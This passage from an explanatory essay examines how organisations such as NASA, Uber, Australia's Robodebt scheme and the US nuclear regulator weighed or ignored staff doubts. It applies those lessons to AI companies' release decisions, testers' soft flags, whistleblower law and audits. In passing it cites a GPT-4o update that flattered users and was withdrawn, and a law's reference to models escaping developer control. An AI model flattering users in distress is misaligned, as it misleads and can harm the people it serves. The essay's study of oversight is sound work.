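| Whether doubts reached those deciding | Not the most senior officials | NTSB's findings record none | Key legal advice stayed in one department |
| What the formal process did | Certified the boosters without mentioning the seals | Banned phones but rarely checked | Let the proposal through without settling its legality |

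The burden of proof matters most when the evidence is inconclusive, as it usually is with a soft flag. In the earlier example, flagged updates had a 31% chance of a serious defect and unflagged ones about 5%. A company that delays an update only when it is 95% sure of a defect will release all of them, so the testers' flags will have no effect. If, with the same evidence, it instead releases an update only when it is 95% sure the update is sound, it will hold the flagged ones and release the others. The drawback is that most of the updates it holds would be sound.

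Organisations usually shift the burden of proof without saying so. Lund said he realised only several days later that Thiokol's position had reversed. Uber's managers did not need proof that one operator was enough, partly because Arizona had no approval process that required it.

Following procedure mostly hid the faults. At NASA, the booster managers did not classify damage to the seals as an anomaly, so they didn't log it, and Aldrich never learned of it through the anomaly-tracking system. On the morning of the launch, an inspection crew measured about 8°F on part of the right-hand booster. The reading was one of the most important facts of the day, but the crew correctly followed the process and didn't report it, because NASA had no launch rule about surface temperatures.

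The organisations' records also let investigators expose these faults later. NASA's engineers had documented the damage so thoroughly that investigators could trace it flight by flight, and Uber's cameras showed where the operator was looking. In both organisations, the useful information existed before anyone died, but nobody with the power to halt operations had a reason to look at it.

### Hindsight and selection

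Investigators start from a failure and work backwards, so their inquiries can't show how often overruled doubts were mistaken. Suppose managers overrule 200 warnings and disaster follows 10 of them. Investigators who study those 10 disasters will find an overruled warning before every one, even though no disaster followed the other 190. Some of those 190 decisions may still have been bad gambles that turned out well, but studying only the disasters can't show how many.

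The inquiry reports also contain little about the doubts that managers heeded. NASA did not always put the schedule first. It delayed launches so often that the press mocked it. It had put off Challenger's last flight three times, and the same booster engineers had once caused a two-month delay.

Hindsight also makes warnings look clearer than they were. In a 1985 memo, Boisjoly warned of "catastrophe" if nobody fixed the joints, but Vaughan found that NASA used the word as a formal category for what would happen if a part failed, and that more than 700 parts were in the same category as the boosters. Engineers who wanted to alarm one another spoke of having "a bad day".

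Knowledge of the outcome also influenced the choice of witnesses. Of the 15 working engineers on the conference call, the presidential commission heard from the seven who opposed the launch and none of those who supported it. Boisjoly testified that no engineer had spoken in favour, which could still be true if the supporters kept quiet. The commission also had only about three months to investigate, whereas Vaughan spent nearly ten years on her research. Her account has a weakness too, because she relied heavily on interviews that investigators recorded after the accident, when everyone involved had reason to justify themselves.

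These problems affect Robodebt least. The 2014 written legal advice was clear that the scheme did not accord with the law, so nobody needs hindsight to understand it. But it was an expert's answer to a legal question, so it is less useful for understanding vague doubts like those of OpenAI's testers. The Challenger engineers' doubts are a much closer match.

### What carries over to AI companies

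An AI company that compares each update with the one before could easily come to accept faults gradually. Suppose a chatbot encourages a bad plan in 2% of test conversations, and managers approve any update that is no more than one percentage point worse than the last. After five updates the rate could reach 7%, an increase they would have rejected in a single update. The version of GPT-4o before the one OpenAI withdrew had already become too flattering.

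Large AI companies also lose detail as reports move up, because their executives can't read every tester's notes. They have the same demand for numbers, so a tester who says a model feels slightly off is in much the same position as Boisjoly, who had seen the black grease on the seals himself but had no figure to give NASA.

AI companies can learn much faster than NASA could. The shuttle had flown only 24 times before Challenger's last launch, while a chatbot can have millions of conversations in a day. Staff who suspect a fault can often test for it the same afternoon, so companies can more easily take their doubts seriously and have less excuse for ignoring them.

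The biggest difference is that a company can usually withdraw a chatbot update, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o in about a day, while nobody could call back the shuttle. When a mistake is easy to undo, it makes sense to require less proof of safety before launch. Like the case for releasing early, this argument doesn't apply to harm that the company can't undo or that happens before any release.

Even a reversible decision can stay in place for years. The Australian government could have stopped sending Robodebt notices at any time, and Uber could have quickly put the second operator back in the car. OpenAI acted within days because its users complained loudly in public about an obvious fault. People who received false debt notices often couldn't tell that the calculation was wrong, and those who contested the notices mostly did so individually.

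## Ways to give doubts weight, and the evidence that they work

An organisation that wants doubts to affect its decisions can change who may stop a release, what staff gain by objecting or what managers must do with an objection. Most of these remedies come from outside AI, and few organisations that use them have checked whether their decisions improved.

### Power to hold a release

The most direct remedy is to let someone outside the product team stop a launch. After losing the shuttle Columbia in 2003, NASA divided authority over its missions. Programme managers control budgets and schedules, while engineers and safety specialists with *technical authority* report through a separate chain of managers. A specialist who thinks a risk is too high can refuse to accept it, and the programme manager must then take the dispute to more senior officials. Under that rule, the argument about Challenger's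 seals would probably have reached the top of the shuttle programme.

It is hard to tell how much this has helped. Harrison (2018), in *Differing Views Program Improvement Project*, reviewed arrangements for dissent at NASA and three other organisations. The review was for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses and inspects nuclear plants. NASA measured how well its arrangements worked only through staff survey questions. Such surveys can show whether engineers feel free to object, but not how many accidents a refusal prevented.

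AI companies' published policies rarely describe anything similar. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored the safety policies of 12 AI companies against practices in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Seven scored 10% or less for having people whose job is to challenge management's decisions, and none scored above 50%. Nvidia's policy mentions risk teams with the authority to intervene but doesn't define their roles. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer approves releases, but the policy doesn't make clear whether the officer is one of the decision-makers or checks their decisions independently. G42, a company in the United Arab Emirates, has a committee made up of its heads of responsible AI and technology risk and its chief lawyer, none of whom has a product job.

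These policies mainly concern catastrophic risks, so they would have done little to help the people who found GPT-4o slightly off. OpenAI's later promise to block launches based on qualitative evidence does cover such doubts.

Blocking power can fail if the person who holds it depends on the people she may have to overrule. If the head of product sets her pay, she has a reason to refuse only when disaster is certain. She may also become too cautious if the company blames her for every launch that goes wrong but never for a needless delay. Her safest choice is then to block anything with the slightest risk, and her managers will soon find a way to bypass her.

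A smaller power might avoid both problems. The bank in the earlier examples could let any experienced tester hold a launch for three days without proof. The launch would then go ahead unless a manager extended the hold, and the manager would have to record the reasons either way. At the rates in the soft-flag example, testers would flag 195 of every 1,000 updates, so the holds would delay each update by about 0.6 days on average. Three days would have been enough to test GPT-4o for flattery.

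### Rewards for careful work

A company can also make objecting less damaging to a person's career. Rewards for dissent are rare, but an older NRC directive is meant to recognise people whose formal objections "resulted in significant contributions to the mission of the agency".

That wording favours objections that turn out to be useful. In the soft-flag example, only 31% of flags pointed to a real defect. If employers rewarded only those, testers would get nothing for the other 69%, even when the company had been right to look. Rewarding good reasoning would be fairer, though managers would disagree about what counts as good. Paying for each flag would be worse, because testers could earn more by reporting every passing worry.

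The case for giving launches less weight in promotion rests mostly on theory. In the earlier model of an engineer who divides effort between shipping and judgment, a smaller reward for shipping leads to more careful judgment, but too small a reward stops the shipping. That suggests reducing the weight of launches before dropping them as a criterion. No AI company appears to have published a comparison of its decisions before and after such a change. A large company could run the comparison by changing the promotion criteria in some product groups a year before the others.

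Google's developers and reliability engineers share a quarterly limit on failures, called an *error budget*, which changes the reward in a different way. If the budget is 0.001% of requests and a bad release causes 0.0002% to fail, that release uses a fifth of the budget. A careless release today can therefore prevent another next month, which gives developers their own reason to test carefully. Google recommends the method based on long experience, which is weaker evidence than a controlled comparison.

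A chatbot company could adapt it for faults that people can count. Suppose staff read 2,000 randomly chosen conversations a week and the company tolerates harmful flattery in 1% of them, or 20. At that rate, the weekly count would usually fall between 11 and 29 by chance. If the true rate doubled to 2%, the count would be about 40, and the readers would soon notice. Because the limit is fixed, managers could not let the fault grow by one percentage point with each update, as happened in the earlier example of gradual acceptance.

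The readers should not report to the product team, because that team benefits whenever they classify a borderline reply as harmless. An error budget may also weaken the position of a tester who notices a fault that nobody is counting, because a manager can reply that the team is well within budget.

### Formal dissent at a nuclear regulator

Procedures that oblige managers to answer an objection are much better documented. An NRC employee who disagrees with a draft document can refuse to endorse it and explain why in writing, which the agency calls non-concurrence. Once the agency has taken a position, an employee can challenge it by filing a differing professional opinion. Traditionally, a three-person panel reviewed the opinion and a senior manager then made a decision, which the employee could appeal to the agency's top staff official. The agency publishes summaries of the decisions.

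The NRC (2014) counted 28 differing professional opinions since 2004 and had decided 24 of them. It surveyed the 12 objectors who still worked there, and nine replied. All nine said management had heard their views, seven said the process had added value to the final decision, and six had received an award. These answers are encouraging, but the survey excluded anyone who had left after a bad experience. The agency also didn't report how many decisions changed, and the process could add value without changing a decision, for example by improving its explanation.

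Other objectors had a much worse time. Government Executive's *Staffers at Nuclear Regulatory Commission Report Backlash After Dissent* (2014) describes a survey in which about three-quarters of staff who had formally objected reported poor performance reviews afterwards. A quarter thought they had missed a promotion because they objected, and only 32% said the agency had fully considered their views before deciding. The survey probably covered non-concurrence. If so, the objectors were holding up colleagues' unfinished work, which may have caused more resentment than challenging a settled position would have.

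The agency's inspector general checked some of these complaints in 2010 and found that several people had received lower scores in their first review after objecting. The inspector general could not show that the objection was the reason. This account comes from an internal study of reprisal that the NRC released with its *Response to Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) Request* (2018).

The study also shows how slowly trust can grow. In 1994, the agency already had a procedure for dissent, but only 25% of staff thought the climate for using it was favourable, and some called using it "suicidal to your career". The share who thought it safe to speak up rose from 45% in 1998 to 77% in 2015, but did not improve significantly after 2009. The agency changed many other things in those years, so the procedure may account for little of the rise. In 2015, about 15% of staff would still not use the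 formal processes, mostly because they feared the consequences.

Critics can overstate this evidence too. The NRC had blacked out the survey answers of people who filed differing professional opinions, but sources gave an uncensored page to Dave Lochbaum of the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group. Lochbaum pointed out in *NRC's Reprisal Study Reveals Safety Agency Has a Chilled Work Environment* (2018) that 100% of those who answered in 2016 reported a negative consequence, but he acknowledged that this could be a single person.

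Harrison collected more than 400 concerns about the process and found that objectors mostly doubted whether it worked, while the managers who decided cases mostly complained about the time it took. He recommended keeping the process open to everyone but spending less effort on minor or repeated issues. He also recommended using a neutral person, such as an ombudsman, to settle disputes early and keep objectors from having a bad experience. The US Food and Drug Administration, also in his comparison, requires a manager who rejects a recommendation to explain why in a memo. Its survey results improved after it made differing opinions more visible.

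In March 2026 the NRC set much shorter deadlines for handling objections. According to Nuclear News' *NRC rolls out changes to Differing Views Program* (2026), a non-concurrence had typically taken 59 working days and should now take 11 to 15. The target for a differing professional opinion fell from 135 working days, which the agency had often missed, to 11 to 21. Staff now screen each objection for its importance to safety, check whether the agency has answered it before, and put other work aside until they have dealt with it. Two trial cases took an average of 7.5 working days.

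Those trials show that the agency can answer faster. They don't show whether it will still find the objections that matter, and two cases would be too few to tell. Screening also depends on staff recognising an important doubt before they investigate it. NASA's managers had accepted the damage to the shuttle's seals, so Boisjoly's worry might have scored low on a screen that relied on their view of the risk. A safer design would let an objector ask someone outside the team to repeat the screening.

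### Asking staff for their doubts

A formal dissent process only helps people willing to start a dispute. An employer can instead ask everyone what worries them, so that a tester doesn't have to raise the subject.

Tamme and Levin (2026), in *AI-Mediated Employee Voice and Performance*, designed a randomised trial of two ways to ask employees for their views. It would divide about 2,000 consultants at a global strategy firm into three groups. One group would have no structured way to give their views, one would answer surveys with support from a human coach, and one would have a weekly conversation with an AI agent. After three to six months, the researchers would compare the groups on how many suggestions the firm carried out, how the consultants felt and how their performance ratings changed.

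The paper sets out a plan and has no results. Tamme and Levin expect that an AI agent may gather more usable suggestions but leave people feeling less heard. They report that about 60% of consultants responded to the firm's existing survey in 2025, and that only about 19% of the surveys in a sample month contained a written comment. A company that relied on a form like this would miss most hesitations, which are hard to express as a score from 1 to 4.

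Even a clear result would leave the main question about AI releases open, because the trial measures consultants' performance, and a tester may improve a launch decision without improving her own ratings. Some consultants may also be less candid if they know that the researchers must link their answers to their later evaluations.

There is some evidence that employers act on concerns once they have a system for tracking them. Tamme and Levin cite a study by Romney and others of 555 suggestions and concerns that employees raised over four years. The organisation acted on 71% of them on average and on 83% of the urgent ones, and people who reported problems were more likely to get an urgent response. But the study covered only what employees chose to raise, so it probably misses doubts they thought hopeless or dangerous to mention.

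An AI company could run a more relevant trial by choosing a random half of the models it tests and privately asking testers whether they would release each one, as suggested earlier. Managers would see the answers without names. For the other half, managers would hear only what testers volunteered. If the private answers led managers to find more faults without many more wasted delays, the company should keep asking for them.

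### Legal protection and published promises

A tester may say nothing in a private survey if she expects her employer to identify and punish her. California's SB 53, which became law in September 2025, gives some protection to staff at companies that develop the most powerful models. According to the Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, any employee of such a company may report a breach of the law to the authorities, including the company's failure to follow its published safety framework. Employees responsible for managing the risk of critical safety incidents may also report a serious danger even if nobody has broken a law.

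The largest developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel. Greenberg Traurig's *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector* (2025) explains that they must send monthly updates to the person who used the channel and quarterly summaries to their officers and directors. These duties address the fear of being ignored as well as the fear of punishment. A tester who learns from an update that nobody has looked into her concern can take it further.

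But the law doesn't cover most soft flags. The danger has to involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. It must also come from certain causes, such as help with a biological weapon or a model that escapes its developer's control. A chatbot that flatters people in distress doesn't qualify, even if it harms many people one at a time. The law also doesn't protect contractors, who often do safety testing.

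Even a tester who is worried about biological weapons could lack legal protection. She may use the anonymous channel if she believes in good faith that there is a danger, but the act protects her from retaliation only if she has "reasonable cause to believe" it. If her name leaks and a court finds that she had only a hunch, she may have no claim under the act. The state can fine a company at most $10,000 for retaliation, which is trivial for a company with revenue above $500 million, although she could also sue for damages.

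SB 53 could support soft flags indirectly. If a company promised in its safety framework to give a written answer to every tester's doubt about a catastrophic risk before launch, breaking that promise might violate the law. Any employee could report the violation, and the company could be fined up to $1 million. But Stelling and colleagues note that the law leaves unclear what counts as violating a framework, and the threat of a fine also gives companies a reason to promise less.

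Other jurisdictions fill some of the gaps. In *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) noted that New York and Illinois were considering bills on advanced AI. Both states have since passed laws that take effect at the start of 2027. New York's RAISE Act gives large developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, compared with 15 days for most incidents in California. Illinois's SB 315 will require annual independent audits from 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster. For a worried tester, New York's older whistleblower law may be more useful than either new law, because it covers contractors and applies even if only one person is in danger of significant harm.

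The European Union's AI Act lets people complain to the authorities that supervise the market, and builds on a general directive that protects whistleblowers. The directive also protects their family members, which would help in the San Francisco area, where both partners in a couple often work in AI.

Beri and Baker recommend a dedicated AI whistleblower office that would pay informants 10% to 30% of any penalty, as American financial regulators do. The money could persuade someone to report a hidden accident, but a doubt about a chatbot's tone would rarely lead to a penalty, and so would rarely earn an award.

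Companies also make their own promises. Stelling and colleagues gave Anthropic and G42 90% each for "speak-up culture", Microsoft and xAI 75%, and OpenAI 25%. Most of the others scored 10% or less. Anthropic promised to protect people who report breaches and not to use contracts that would stop staff from publicly criticising its safety. OpenAI had a whistleblower policy, but its framework did not promise protection from retaliation.

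The scores measure what companies have written down, so they are poor evidence of how freely people speak. OpenAI's testers did voice their doubts about GPT-4o, and managers at a company with an excellent policy may still show annoyance when someone uses it. The promises also mainly cover breaches of the safety policy, so they exclude most soft flags.

### How an auditor could test whether doubts count

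In 2000 the NRC Office of the Inspector General asked whether the agency's dissent procedures were workable and timely, and whether people suffered for using them. An auditor with access to an AI company's records could answer similar questions with numbers, and could learn more than the company's policies reveal.

Suppose 20 testers at an invented firm raise 40 soft flags in a year. The auditor returns two years later and finds the following.

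| Measure | Result | How the firm could game it |
|---|---|---|
| Flags with a written answer | 30 of 40 (75%) | Reply "noted" to everything |
| Flags that changed a decision | 6 of 40 (15%) | Announce a false early launch date, then count the real one as a delay |
| Median time to an answer | 10 working days | Leave out flags that nobody answered |
| False alarms among settled cases | 22 of 32 (69%) | Discourage uncertain doubts |
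| Objectors promoted | 3 of 20 (15%), against 15 of 60 similar colleagues (25%) | Give objectors grander titles and less influence |

The median response time depends on how the auditor treats unanswered flags. The firm answered 16 flags after two days and 14 after ten days, and never answered the other 10. The median is two days among answered flags, but ten days if the auditor counts the unanswered ones as still waiting. The auditor should also check how many answers came before the launch, because later answers can't change the decision.

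To calculate the share of false alarms, the auditor needs to know which doubts were right. Later tests or events settled 32 of the 40 flags, of which 10 involved a real fault and 22 were false alarms. Nobody could settle the other eight, so the true share of false alarms lies between 55% and 75%. Reducing that share is not necessarily an improvement, because a doubt can justify a delay even when most doubts are false alarms, and a low share can mean that testers report only what they can prove.

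The auditor learns most by combining the measures. Of the 10 flags that pointed to a real fault, four changed a decision, compared with one of the 22 false alarms. (The sixth change followed a flag that nobody could confirm or rule out.) The managers were fairly good at telling real faults from false alarms, but they still let six real faults through. The auditor should read what they wrote about those six at the time to see whether they had a respectable reason for being wrong, such as having tested 200 conversations and found nothing, or a poor one, such as having already told the press.

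The promotion figures are only weak evidence against the firm. If each objector had the same 25% chance of promotion as their colleagues, three or fewer of the 20 would be promoted about 23% of the time. The auditor would need several years of data, or could compare each objector's performance reviews from before and after the flag. The count also needs to include people who left, or the firm could improve its figures by driving objectors out.

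Doubts that nobody recorded are the biggest gap. Harrison warned that the number of formal objections can rise or fall for good or bad reasons, so 40 flags might come from a firm where staff speak freely or one where they are afraid to. If private questions before each launch had turned up 100 doubts, including the 40 on record, the firm would have answered 30 of 100 doubts rather than 30 of 40, and its rate would fall from 75% to 30%. Managers could also keep awkward doubts out of the records by asking testers to phone instead of writing, so the auditor should interview some testers without their managers present.

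Few AI companies have promised anyone this kind of access. Stelling and colleagues rated 12 companies, and seven scored zero for internal audit of AI risks. All 12 scored zero for promising to let outside evaluators write their reports without interference.

### Too many flags, defensive flags and the cost of waiting

Managers may fear that encouraging doubts will produce more flags than they can handle. The NRC's experience is somewhat reassuring, because staff use its formal procedures about ten times a year or less, while the agency makes thousands of decisions. Soft flags would be more common, since raising one takes less effort and courage. Still, if each of the invented firm's 40 flags took two working days to investigate, they would take 80 days in total, about a third of one person's year. At 400 flags the firm would need three or four people, which a large AI company could easily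 afford. But the extra flags would probably be weaker, and managers might start to ignore all flags, which is a harder problem than staffing.

Some flags would also be defensive. A tester who objects to every release can never be blamed for a bad one, but her objections carry no information. The firm could discourage this by asking each tester to estimate the chance of a serious fault in every candidate model, then scoring the estimates. One common score is the square of the gap between the estimate and the outcome, where a fault counts as 1 and no fault as 0, so lower is better. If 10% of models have a fault, a tester who always says 30% will average 0.13, while one who always says 10% will average 0.09. Exaggerating the risk therefore worsens a tester's score, and she can improve on 0.09 only by telling good models from bad ones. With only a few releases a year, the scores would take a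 long time to become informative, so the firm should also score estimates for the candidates it rejects.

Delay can also do harm. Mike King, the NRC's executive director for operations, told Nuclear News that many of the objections that had taken so long "are not all that safety significant". *Improving Nuclear Regulatory Commission Organizational Culture* (Lutz and Cole, 2025), which drew on a workshop of former commissioners, managers and staff, recommends that the agency keep its dissent procedures but match the effort to the safety risk and create ways to settle disputes before they escalate. Lutz and Cole work for the Nuclear Innovation Alliance, which wants faster licensing of new reactors, so they have an interest in reducing delay. But the point applies to AI too. If the bank's new chatbot corrects an interest rate that misleads 50 customers a day, holding it back for three days over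 its tone would give 150 more people the wrong figure. The bank could avoid this by releasing the correction separately.

Competition is a weaker objection to short holds than to long ones. At an average hold of 0.6 days per update, a company with five major updates a year would lose about three days a year. A rival is unlikely to gain much from that, and the company might save more time by avoiding the withdrawal of one update.

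Competition makes a pause of several months harder to secure, and an internal veto can't solve this problem because the person who holds it knows that rivals will carry on. Stelling and colleagues observed that some companies judge their own risks relative to competitors' models, which could let the whole industry lower its standards together. They also noted that Anthropic's 2026 policy dropped its earlier promise to pause on its own if necessary, though the company explained its reasons at length. Laws such as those in California, New York and Illinois put similar duties on every large developer they cover, so a company loses less by complying. They require companies to publish plans, report incidents and, in Illinois, accept audits, but none of these duties obliges a company to wait because an experienced tester thinks a model seems slightly off.
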